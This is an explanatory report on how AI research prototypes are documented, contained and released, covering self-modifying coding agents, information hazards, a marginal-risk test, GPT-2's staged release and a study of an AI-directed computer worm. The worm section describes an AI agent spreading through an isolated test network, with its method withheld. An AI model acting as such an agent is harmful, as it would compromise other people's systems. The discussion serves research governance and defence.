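# Releasing AI research prototypes: documentation, containment, publication decisions and archiving

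## What is a research prototype, and which parts of it can be released?

A research prototype is software or a model that researchers build to test an idea rather than to offer as a dependable product. In artificial intelligence, it is often a new way of training a model, or an agent, which is a language model that other software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and work through long tasks. When the experiment ends, the researchers have a result to report and working material such as code, data, records and perhaps a trained model. They have to decide how much of this material to publish, and in what condition.

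### Prototypes and products

In most sciences, software is only a means to a result. Hasselbring, Katz and van Nieuwpoort (2026), in *Technology Research Software*, describe a category of software that is also the result. Their example is a prototype compiler that a computer scientist writes to compare design options for a programming language. They grade such software by technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 to 9. Level 3 is a prototype that validates a first concept, level 6 is a beta version, and level 9 is the final software in actual use. A program can move up the scale. ROAD, which detects anomalies in radio-telescope data, began at level 4 and has reached level 7 as a Dutch institute works to install it in an operating telescope. The same package can also be at level 3 in one project and level 4 in another, so a level applies to a particular use of the software.

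Research institutions often sort software by who will depend on it. *Toward Research Software Categories* (Hasselbring, Druskat and colleagues, 2024) summarises the usual scheme. Class 0 is for personal use on a small scale. Outsiders should be able to use class 1 software and continue its development. Class 2 software requires long-term maintenance and is the basis for developing a product. Class 3 is critical software, where avoiding errors is essential. Most published AI experiments probably fall in class 0 or 1.

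Prototypes are less polished than products partly because research code and production code have different goals. According to *A call to arms* (2023), the goal of research code keeps moving, while production code solves a well-defined task, usually after many people have tried different approaches in research code. Polishing a prototype before anyone knows whether the idea works would waste effort. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) describes a group whose head banned research prototypes as self-defeating and put all new work into a research branch of EiffelStudio, a programming tool that companies use for mission-critical projects. The branch gave the research code a permanent place. It had to keep working with the current production version, but the production team could ignore it. Tools from the branch still needed further engineering before they could move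 into the product.

AI adds a complication, which Shevlane describes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. AI researchers build the working systems they study, and other people can copy, adapt and use them. A zoologist can publish a photograph of a new beetle without handing over the beetle, but an AI researcher who uploads a trained model hands over the model itself. The field has nevertheless treated the upload as a scientific record, and Shevlane writes that such systems travel with a kind of "diplomatic immunity". The label "research prototype" describes how much care went into the software but does not limit what other people can do with it.

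### What an experiment leaves behind

An artefact is anything an experiment produces that someone can share. The table lists the common ones. Not every experiment has all of them.

| Artefact | What a recipient gets | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea, the reported results and an outline of the method | Code, data, computing power and time to rebuild the work |
| Code for training and evaluation | The procedure in working form, and the engineering time it took | Data and computing power, or access to a model |
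| Harness: the code around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and runs its actions | The means of turning a model into an agent | A model |
| Weights: the numbers that make up a trained model | The capability itself, open to further training | Hardware large enough to run it |
| Data | Material for retraining, and for checking bias or errors | Training code and computing power |
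| Prompts | The written instructions, which are easy to copy | A model |
| Logs | The record of what happened in each run, failures included | Time, and some knowledge of the set-up |
| Evolved versions of a system that changes itself | The product of the search without its cost | A model that works well with them |

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, divide these parts into two main groups: those that let people use an existing model (its weights or an online interface) and those that give people the means to build it (papers, code, data and computing power). They count a paper as a release in its own right because a detailed enough paper might let a well-funded group reproduce the model, though they add that a paper is rarely enough in practice. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that nobody can reproduce the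 same model without the original training data, even with the paper, the code and the settings.

Weights deserve the most caution because anyone with a copy and a suitable machine can run them. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor its use and cut off access. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can do neither reliably, and the user can remove safety controls such as content filters. Nobody can recall downloaded code either, but a training script does nothing until someone supplies data and computing power. A plan to release weights slowly may also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

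Evolved versions are newer, and the rule that code merely saves work fits them less well. The clearest example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which rewrites its own code. It starts with one simple coding agent. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive, and a separate model reviews that agent's failures and proposes one improvement. The agent writes the change into a copy of itself, which the system tests and adds to the archive if the copy can still edit code. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

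Anyone who obtains the final agent avoids that expense, saves time, and may also be able to use the agent to improve other models' results. The team ran the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then swapped in other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. An evolved harness can therefore improve a different model's performance without any change to that model's weights. How far this generalises is less clear than Zhang and colleagues suggest. When they repeated the swap with an agent evolved on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the gain was about one percentage point with each of two other models.

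The *Darwin Gödel Machine* team used commercial models through their providers, so it had no weights to release. Its repository contains the starting agent, its tools, the prompts, the evaluation code and the starting agent's logs, with a link to the model output from the experiments. The team also promised the full lineage, a record of which version came from which and what changed at each step. The repository's file list has no separate entry for the evolved agents, so a reader who wants one must look through the linked logs or work from the code changes in the paper's appendix.

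Logs can also contain information that their owners didn't intend to include. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a model to diagnose each SWE-bench failure, with a prompt that included the benchmark's private tests. The coding agent never saw these tests while solving the task, but a complete log of the prompts would contain them. Releasing that log would do little harm because SWE-bench is public, but if the same design used unpublished test items, its logs would reveal them.

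### Changing the harness and changing the weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a self-modifying experiment, in which an AI system changes part of itself and the changed version keeps running. What the team can later release depends heavily on which part changes, but people use the phrase "self-improving AI" whichever part changes.

Most recent work changes the harness. The word has no settled definition, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, acknowledge. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide it into four editable parts:

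- management of context and memory
- control of the agent's loop, including when to stop or hand over a subtask
- the interface through which the model acts, such as shell commands and file edits
- checking and recovery before the task ends

Self-Harness shows the method with the model held still. The system runs a fixed model on a set of tasks and groups the failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits to its own harness, each aimed at one cause. The system tests every edit on the tasks that supplied the failures and on a second set whose run records the model never sees. Let Δ_in and Δ_out be the changes in pass rate on the two sets. The system accepts an edit only if

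Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_out) > 0.

An edit is kept only if neither rate falls and at least one rises. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the pass rate of the model MiniMax M2.5 on the second set rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. The weights and the scoring stayed fixed, so the gain probably came from the changes to the harness. But the second set was used to help decide which edits to keep, so its scores probably overstate the final version's performance somewhat.

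A system can also change its model's weights. In SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model receives new information and writes its own training examples, sometimes with settings for the training run. The model is then trained on that material, which permanently changes its weights. It learns to write better training material through rewards based on how well the updated model performs. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) calls this the parametric form of self-evolution and harness editing the nonparametric form.

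Some experiments are borderline cases. In Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent is allowed to edit a training script, while the data preparation, time budget and evaluation stay fixed. The script trains a model, but that model need not be the one doing the editing. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) offers a sensible way to classify such cases, based on which artefact the search is allowed to modify. This separates agents that change another model from those that change their own parameters.

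A harness edit is ordinary code or text that a reviewer can read line by line and undo, whereas a weight update changes a very large set of numbers that no reviewer can read that way. A team that evolves a harness around a commercial model can publish everything it changed, but its readers still depend on the provider to keep that model available. A team that evolves the weights must publish them to release the evolved version, and it then loses control of them.

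*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the term "self-evolving" for systems that decide when and what to change without a person approving each step. By that standard, a human repair in the middle of a run is part of the result, and readers need to know about it.

### Four decisions, and who sets the rules

Researchers who release a prototype face four decisions that discussions of "openness" tend to run together.

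1. Who may see the work? The answers run from nobody to everyone. Between them lie staged release, which means publishing weaker or partial versions first, and structured access, which means letting people use an artefact without giving them a copy.
2. What do the researchers claim for it? This covers the reported scores, the conditions behind them and the stated maturity of the software.
3. What can it reach while it runs? A sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code, is the usual limit.
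4. What happens when something replaces it? The old version may stay up, carry a warning or disappear.

Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. An agent that nobody outside the laboratory sees can still damage outside systems if it has an open network connection, and a perfectly isolated agent can still have an inflated score. The questions also arise at different times. Limits on a running experiment have to be in place before its first run, long before anyone drafts a paper, while the question of replacement may come up years later, when the original researchers have moved on.

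No single body sets the rules for all four. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the field lacked norms for release, and proposed a review board to develop them case by case. A year later, Solaiman found no overarching standard and no standards body. Conferences judge papers mainly on scientific merit. Shevlane explains that, under their customs, authors can insist on a citation but cannot stop anyone from applying their ideas. The same research community expects authors to publish their code. Laboratories write their own policies, which have differed widely. In 2022 Meta favoured broad release, OpenAI offered the public access only through an online interface, and Google published papers on its largest models but did not release the models. Hosting platforms set terms for what they will store, and the law applies to only some releases.

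### An invented example

Later sections return to the following invented example. A university group builds Whittle, a coding agent that runs on a commercial model and rewrites its own tools. Over 40 rounds, Whittle changes its file editor, its search tool and the program that runs its tests. After each round, the group scores Whittle on the group's own set of 100 programming tasks. These tasks are hidden test data, which the group keeps from the agent and the public so that the scores stay meaningful. Whittle solves 30 tasks at the start and 45 at the end.

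The group wants to publish the paper, the code, the logs and the final version. In the project's first week, a researcher saved a file in the code repository containing a cloud key, a password to the group's rented computers. She deleted the file the next day, but it is still in the repository's history. Some of the logs also quote hidden tasks in full.

The run was also less autonomous than it looks. In round 12 Whittle broke its own file editor, and a researcher repaired it by hand. In round 27 a colleague threw out a version that kept repeating the same command and restarted the run from an older one. Neither recorded their intervention, and the draft paper states that the agent improved without human help.

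Six months after the release, the group publishes a successor with a different design and a higher score, and stops maintaining Whittle. By then other researchers have built on Whittle, and newcomers who visit its page find no mention of the successor.

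## How do researchers decide whether to publish?

The group that built Whittle, the fictional coding agent, wants to publish nearly everything. This is customary in AI research, and groups that never discuss the question usually follow the custom. The decision becomes hard when someone can describe how the release could do harm.

### The case for openness

Researchers who have the code can repeat an experiment, and those who also have the model can check that it performs as its makers claim. A written account always leaves something out, so, as Shevlane explains, researchers treat the model as the best description of itself. Whittle's score rose through 40 rounds of unplanned edits, and a reader with only the paper could do little to check that score.

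Openness also allows outside criticism. Liang and colleagues argue that no developer can foresee every risk of its own model, so people from other institutions, disciplines and cultures need to be able to examine it. Published work lets outsiders see what goes on inside laboratories, and Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider some visibility of this kind necessary for holding laboratories to account.

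Some researchers publish dangerous work to help defenders. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and released the code so others could study the threat and build detectors. The team reasoned that malicious actors could easily build such a model anyway.

### The case for withholding

The most obvious worry is misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used speech generation to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. OpenAI also cited concerns about misuse in 2019 when it held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2.

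Another worry is that publishing research, even safety research, speeds up AI development before anyone knows how to make the results safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) compares safety research to two areas of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the error in a computer's calculations but does not make them faster, so safety work that resembled it would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop the methods that can. MIRI thought its own results might resemble either one, and that nobody could tell which in advance.

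A group can't take back what it has published, but if it waits, it can still publish later. MIRI acknowledges that waiting gives other people less time to build on the result, and that somebody else may waste effort rediscovering it.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave a general name to risks of this kind. An information hazard is a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that can cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes six ways in which information can carry the risk:

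- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In AI, the weights of a dangerous model are probably the nearest equivalent.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Merely showing that something is possible can prompt others to attempt it, so a laboratory that announces a result and keeps the code has still released something.
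- An attention hazard comes from pointing at information that is already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm, and a list of the most promising ones shortens the search.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, such as a firm's way of organising its work.
- A signalling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person who does it. Able researchers may avoid an important subject because cranks are drawn to it.
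- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of presentation. A vivid description can set off states of mind that a dry one would not.

Attention hazards make it hard to write about risk, because a careful list of possible misuses may help a reader who intends harm. Heavy-handed secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

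Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since the benefits of information may be so large that society still produces too little of it. If a partial account creates the danger, the remedy may be to publish more. The hazards therefore don't justify secrecy in general. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious they are, so a group can use his list to identify hazards but not to decide how much weight to give them.

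### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe consider how to weigh the benefits and harms of publication, at least for deliberate misuse. The same publication can help both attackers and people trying to prevent attacks, and the balance depends on the five factors in the table. The first two apply to both sides, and the other three apply to defenders.

| Factor | Attackers gain more when | Defenders gain more when |
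|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual possession: who would have the knowledge without the publication? | Attackers could not discover it or get it from one another | Attackers already have it and defenders do not |
| Ability to absorb and apply it | Attackers follow research and need little else to use it, or can turn a defence into an attack | Attackers would need much more money or skill, or defenders can turn knowledge of an attack into a defence |
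| Resources for finding a solution | Few people will work on one | The publication prompts many people to work on one |
| Availability of a solution | The weakness is fundamental, or the attack overwhelms any defence | A small change removes the weakness, or detection is enough to stop the attack |
| Cost of spreading the solution | Many people must change their hardware or habits | One operator can make the change for everyone |

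The case for publishing is usually strong for flaws in ordinary software. The vendor can often write a repair within weeks and send it out automatically, so security researchers tend to publish flaws after warning the vendor. The case is weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems one building at a time. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge design helps someone make a bomb but does not help anyone protect against one.

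Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles flaws in locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software. The telephone fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no patch can change that habit. Detectors help somewhat, but attackers can train against them. When the Grover team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication worsens security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on general properties of the two fields, not a count of cases, so it is only a reasonable starting assumption.

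It may also fit some kinds of AI better than others. Whittle writes and repairs code, so it is most likely to be misused to attack software, where fixes spread easily. That brings Whittle closer to the favourable case, provided that maintainers can fix flaws as quickly as attackers find them.

A paper, its code and its model weights help different people. Attackers gain most from a publication when they are skilled enough to use it but not to make the discovery themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A scientific insight helps highly capable attackers who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less capable attackers, because an expert could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. A research group can therefore make different publication decisions about its paper, code and weights.

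### Marginal risk

Shevlane and Dafoe leave the wider benefits of science out of their framework, and a decision has to put them back. It also has to separate the harm that a release causes from the harm that would happen anyway. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Let p₁ be the chance of harm if the group releases the work, p₀ the chance if it does not, and H the size of the harm. If B is the benefit of release, measured in the same units as H, the group should publish if

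B > (p₁ − p₀) × H.

Suppose the Whittle group is deciding whether to publish the final version of its agent, and fears that criminals will use it to break into small companies' systems. The numbers here are invented. The group puts the benefit at 20 units and the harm at 1,000.

| Situation | p₀ | p₁ | Marginal risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few criminals could build or obtain such an agent | 1% | 5% | 40 | Withhold |
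| Criminals can already get similar agents | 4% | 5% | 10 | Publish |
| As above, but publication leads companies to fix their weaknesses | 4% | 2% | −20 | Publish |

The first two rows have the same agent and the same chance of harm after release. They differ only in p₀, which reverses the decision. The decision changes at a p₀ of 3%, where the marginal risk equals the benefit. A group that looked only at p₁ × H would get 50 in both rows and withhold both times. In the third row, publication makes harm less likely, so it would be worthwhile even if it had no other benefit.

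The most disputed part of the calculation is what may count towards p₀. Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers have already revealed most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments and have researchers ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. If three of the four percentage points in the second row came from a rival group's expected paper, this rule would bring p₀ back to 1% and change the answer to "withhold".

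The rule makes sense for work that nobody has published yet. If every group assumes the others will publish, they all publish, and each can claim that its own paper made no difference. The rule is harder to accept for work that is already public, since the field cannot withdraw it. A group that follows the rule alone may also give up the benefits of publishing without preventing the harm. The rule probably deserves more weight when other groups are likely to show the same restraint.

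The formula is also imprecise, because it depends on the difference between two guesses. In the second row, the decision would reverse if p₀ were off by little more than one percentage point, or if the harm were 10,000 units instead of 1,000. The formula also treats the choice as publish or never publish, although a group can usually wait and learn more. Publication can't be undone, which is a reason to wait when the two sides are close.

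### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

Few research groups have a routine for asking these questions. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, tried to provide one after two years of meetings with researchers. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

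1. **Report more in papers.** Authors should state what they have contributed and why they did the work, discuss its possible consequences, and give the computing power they used. The last figure indicates what an imitator would need. Authors should concentrate on the "marginal capability increase" from their own work and cite others on the general risks.
2. **Make discussion of consequences normal.** Researchers can hold seminars on the possible effects of their work, and ask colleagues, supervisors and people in other disciplines what they foresee.
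3. **Review consequences earlier.** Research leaders should raise the subject while a project is still an idea, when a team can change its plans cheaply. High-stakes work calls for a more thorough review.
4. **Commend people who identify harms.** Researchers may keep quiet because they fear losing funding, having a paper rejected, or being overtaken by a rival during a long review. Leaders should treat a warning as a valuable contribution.
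5. **Widen peer review.** Reviewers should judge how well authors have engaged with the consequences, much as they judge how well authors know the earlier literature. They should not decide at this stage whether the work is too dangerous to publish.
6. **Set up a separate review of risky papers.** A group of experts from several disciplines should consider papers that reviewers flag, and look for a way to publish them in some form. It should not rely only on the risks that the authors list, because authors would then have a reason to hide the worst ones.

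The first recommendation is close to the marginal-risk test and has the same weakness. Partnership on AI concedes that a small improvement can be enough to make people adopt a harmful technology widely, and leaves such cases to the separate review.

The recommendations would take time from authors and already overstretched reviewers. The Partnership also warns that authors might play down their contribution to avoid having to discuss it, that a published list of misuses could guide attackers, and that a completed review could make people feel safer than they are. It offered the six recommendations as a first step to test and revise, and had no evidence yet on how well they worked. Keeping the fifth recommendation separate from the sixth still looks sound, since authors have little reason to be candid if it could get their paper rejected.

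### What organisations have done

In 2018, MIRI reversed the usual default, placing the burden of proof on B in the formula. It decided that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

MIRI withheld research partly because it feared helping AI developers. It also thought that its half-formed ideas were of little use to others, and that explaining them took time away from research. It reported that its researchers thought more freely in closed meetings because they did not have to check each idea for danger before voicing it. This evidence comes only from the researchers' own accounts, without any comparison. MIRI expected the policy to bring weaker recruitment, less outside feedback, harder fundraising and the trouble of keeping secrets, and it called these drawbacks substantial.

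Four years later, the AI safety company Conjecture published its own rules, the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Conjecture complained that people had written a great deal about information hazards but had seldom turned the discussion into rules an organisation could follow. The policy mainly covers information that would hasten artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It seems to be more a procedure than a test. Apart from a short list of subjects that Conjecture presumes to be hazardous, project leads and a coordinator appear to judge each case. A procedure at least makes somebody responsible for the decision, though two careful coordinators could still reach opposite answers.

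Journalists made Google DeepMind's restrictions on publishing public. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* spoke to seven current and former scientists at the laboratory. They said stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that the company also imposed a six-month embargo on work it considered strategic. One current researcher could not imagine the laboratory now releasing Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The head of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, warned that the restrictions would stifle innovation.

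The three organisations had different reasons for restricting information. MIRI and Conjecture feared what faster AI progress would bring, while the DeepMind scientists described a company that wanted to stop helping its competitors. A delay can protect a commercial lead even if nobody uses the time, but it protects the public only if somebody prepares a defence, as software vendors do when a researcher warns them about a flaw.

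### Who should judge?

A laboratory that withholds work for commercial reasons can claim to be acting for safety, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference. Partnership on AI acknowledges this. Reports about DeepMind show why outsiders might reasonably be suspicious. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats the scientists' claim that the laboratory held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A rival's weakness might be a hazard until the rival has fixed it, but it is much harder to think of a safety reason for hiding one's own poor results.

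The problem is older than AI. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes from access to secrets.

Researchers who want to publish also have a stake in the decision. Shevlane notes that publications bring AI researchers jobs and promotions, and Bostrom expects scholars to favour their own fields. A company may set H too high when secrecy suits it, while a university group like Whittle's may set p₀ too high because it wants the paper. Both errors are easy to make in good faith, since nobody can measure either number directly. This is a reason to involve outsiders in decisions to publish as well as decisions to withhold.

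The review board that Liang and colleagues proposed at Stanford in 2022 is the most detailed plan for doing so. It would work in five steps:

1. A developer announces which models it will make available and what research it most wants.
2. An outside researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, with the access needed and a plan for managing the risks.
3. At least three members of the board, including the developer, assess the proposal.
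4. The board recommends approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the access.

The board would include people from universities, industry and civil society, because the public would have little reason to trust one that developers dominated. A developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would know it had done so.

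That publicity partly answers the charge of disguised commercial secrecy, because a company that kept refusing access against the board's advice would have to explain itself. But the board would consider only requests to use models, not papers, so it could do nothing if a laboratory decided not to publish an unflattering study. The developer would also choose which models to offer.

A board with a broader mandate could read withheld papers in confidence and publish only its verdict and reasons. The United States has a roughly similar advisory board for biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. It once recommended that researchers remove parts of their work, then reversed its advice after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the researchers would have complied. Even a board with strong powers would depend on laboratories to submit their work.

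The Whittle group has no such board, but it can still follow the Partnership's advice to ask people outside the project. It will learn more if they estimate p₀ and H before seeing the group's figures.

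## What can be released when full publication is judged too risky?

If the outsiders the Whittle group consults think the risk of publishing the final agent slightly exceeds the benefit, the group could still hold everything back for a few months, publish the paper without the agent, or keep the agent on its own server and let other researchers send it tasks. These options differ in what they let outsiders check and how they can go wrong.

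### From closed to open

Solaiman arranges the ways of releasing a generative AI system along a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to research but harder to control. At the first level, outsiders cannot use any part of the system and may not even know it exists. The second level is staged release. The third is hosted access, where people type requests into a website or chat program, and the fourth is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send the requests. The fifth level covers downloadable systems, whose users get the model but perhaps not its training data. The sixth covers fully open systems, such as BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together.

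At most levels the developer can also choose who gets access. The gradient covers access to models, so it doesn't include redacted papers. But the table puts delay and redaction at the closed end, where they seem to fit best.

| Option | What outsiders can verify | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: the work comes out whole, but later | Nothing until then | Another group publishes first, or nobody uses the time to prepare |
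| Redaction: the paper comes out without its most dangerous details | Whether the remaining argument and figures hold together | Skilled readers fill the gaps, or the cuts remove what reviewers need |
| Staged release: weaker versions come out before the full one | The behaviour of the versions already out | The full version leaks, or somebody else builds it |
| Structured access: people use the work on the developer's machines | How it responds to their own tests | Users find harmful uses that the controls miss, or the developer shuts out its critics |
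| Sharing with vetted researchers: the developer approves recipients one by one | Recipients can check whatever they receive, and everyone else has to trust them | The developer picks friendly recipients, or one of them leaks a copy |
| Gated download: anyone who meets set conditions gets a copy | Recipients can run and alter the work themselves | Recipients pass copies to people who do not meet the conditions |

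Structured access works best when outsiders mainly need to know how a system behaves. The developer keeps control of the system and can limit the number of requests, while outsiders run their own tests. These tests sometimes reveal more than the developer disclosed. Solaiman gives the example of EleutherAI, a research collective that worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API. Attackers can probe a model in the same way, and some attacks require only the ability to send queries.

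A developer that controls access can withdraw it, so an auditor may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors would have less to fear from the developer, and the board could choose testers who would try a wider range of uses.

Gates on downloads are weaker. Solaiman considers them an unreliable technical barrier, because researchers share weights and passwords with colleagues and the developer cannot see when this happens. Gates still slow the spread of a model, which may be enough if the developer only needs a few months.

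*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, has a "research release" category for restricted releases that demonstrate an idea. One test for this category is whether the model has limited functionality and robustness compared with commercial equivalents. This test is a reasonable guide to how dangerous most prototypes are, but a poor one for an evolved harness, which can make a commercial model more capable.

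Whittle is such a harness. The group could publish the paper and the starting agent, then host the final agent and let other researchers send it their own programming tasks. Those researchers could test whether the final agent's reported gain over the starting agent carries over to new tasks, without seeing the final agent's code or the hidden tasks. The group would have to pay for the commercial model and keep a server running. When the money ran out, outsiders would lose their only means of checking the final agent.

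### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is an unusually well-documented trial of staged release. GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), the nine months gave OpenAI time to study the risks at each size and gave everyone else time to adapt.

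OpenAI's staged release also relied on vetted sharing. Under agreements with OpenAI, research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the larger versions before the public could get them.

The Cornell group asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. It cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. Staged release is well suited to producing this kind of evidence because developers can compare each version with one that people already have.

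Other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and produced examples for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in August that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It published the detector anyway to help researchers, and acknowledged that this would also help people evade it.

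OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were writing code for it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the early interest to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have slightly increased the risk by drawing attention to misuse. They acknowledge that monitoring forums reveals little about governments or sophisticated criminals.

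By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, the model it was withholding. A student in Munich decided against publishing a copy after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field a complete test case. The final stage of the delay can't have kept much from anyone with the skill to use these alternatives.

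It is hard to say whether the staging prevented harm. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, but that would be expected whether the delay worked or GPT-2 was too unreliable to interest criminals. There is better evidence that the release influenced other developers. For instance, the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that matched the public versions of GPT-2 in size.

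The partnerships were slow to arrange because each required detailed negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics projects do with their data. They also warned that every additional partner makes a leak more likely.

### How "staged release" lost its precise meaning

OpenAI used the term "staged release" for publishing a model's weights in steps. A later essay, *Staged release*, describes how the term became vaguer once most leading models were available only through an API. It can now mean starting with a weaker model, with a small number of users, or with some features switched off, such as the ability to train the model further.

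Each stage of GPT-2's release gave the public a permanent copy to examine. A release to a few selected customers gives everyone else nothing to examine, and those customers may later lose their access. The advantage of this newer form is that the developer can reverse it.

The essay expresses doubt that staged release adds much when each model is only slightly better than the last and the developer's other safeguards are good, but expects it to matter more once small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible. A laboratory that announces a staged release should say what it is staging, because limiting who can use a model offers different protection from limiting what the model can do.

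### The worm study's release plan

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team led from the University of Toronto built an AI-directed worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. The team ran it only inside an isolated network. In June 2026, they published the finding without releasing the worm.

The team had begun to limit the risk well before publication. It avoided improvements that would help the worm hide, unless the demonstration required them. Leaving such features out is more reliable than redacting them later, because there is no working version to leak.

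The release plan treats each part of the work differently.

| Part | Status in the June paper | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Public, without parts of the method, details of the harness and some minor experimental details | Whether the argument and figures are consistent |
| Test environment | The team promises to make it open source "upon publication" | Once it is out, how difficult the targets were |
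| Code, settings and experimental data | Only the team has access | Nothing |
| Access for vetted researchers | The university is setting up a process | Nothing yet; approved researchers could later examine the worm itself |

Guan and colleagues say they weighed each cut against its effect on other researchers' ability to understand the threat. Readers can still use the published averages to check some of the results. Over 15 runs, the worm gained control of an average of 23.1 of the test network's 33 machines, or 70.0%. The paper reports 73.8%, apparently because the team divided 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified. Fortune (2026) repeated the figure as "nearly three-quarters" of the network. The error doesn't affect the paper's main conclusion. But nobody outside the team can check the averages themselves, because the data behind them are private.

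The paper reports that every target had at least one weakness the worm could exploit and that the network had no antivirus software or active firewall, so readers can tell that the results do not show how the worm would perform against a well-defended company. The promised test environment would let them examine the targets and try other agents on them, but not confirm what this worm did. The environment is due "upon publication", and the paper was still under peer review in June, so the wait may be long.

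Before releasing the paper, the team consulted the university and informed several Canadian government bodies, which U of T Engineering News describes as working in national science, security and defence. The paper's ethics statement doesn't name these bodies or report what they advised, so readers can't tell whether anyone objected. The government also wasn't fully independent of the project, since its defence research agency was a partner in one of the project's grants. The consultation was still better than none, but the public can't judge how good it was.

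Redaction also can't hide the most basic finding, that such a worm is possible. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, argues that others are already working on similar systems in secret and that defenders need time to prepare. If he is right, the paper adds little risk, but secret work is hard for readers to confirm.

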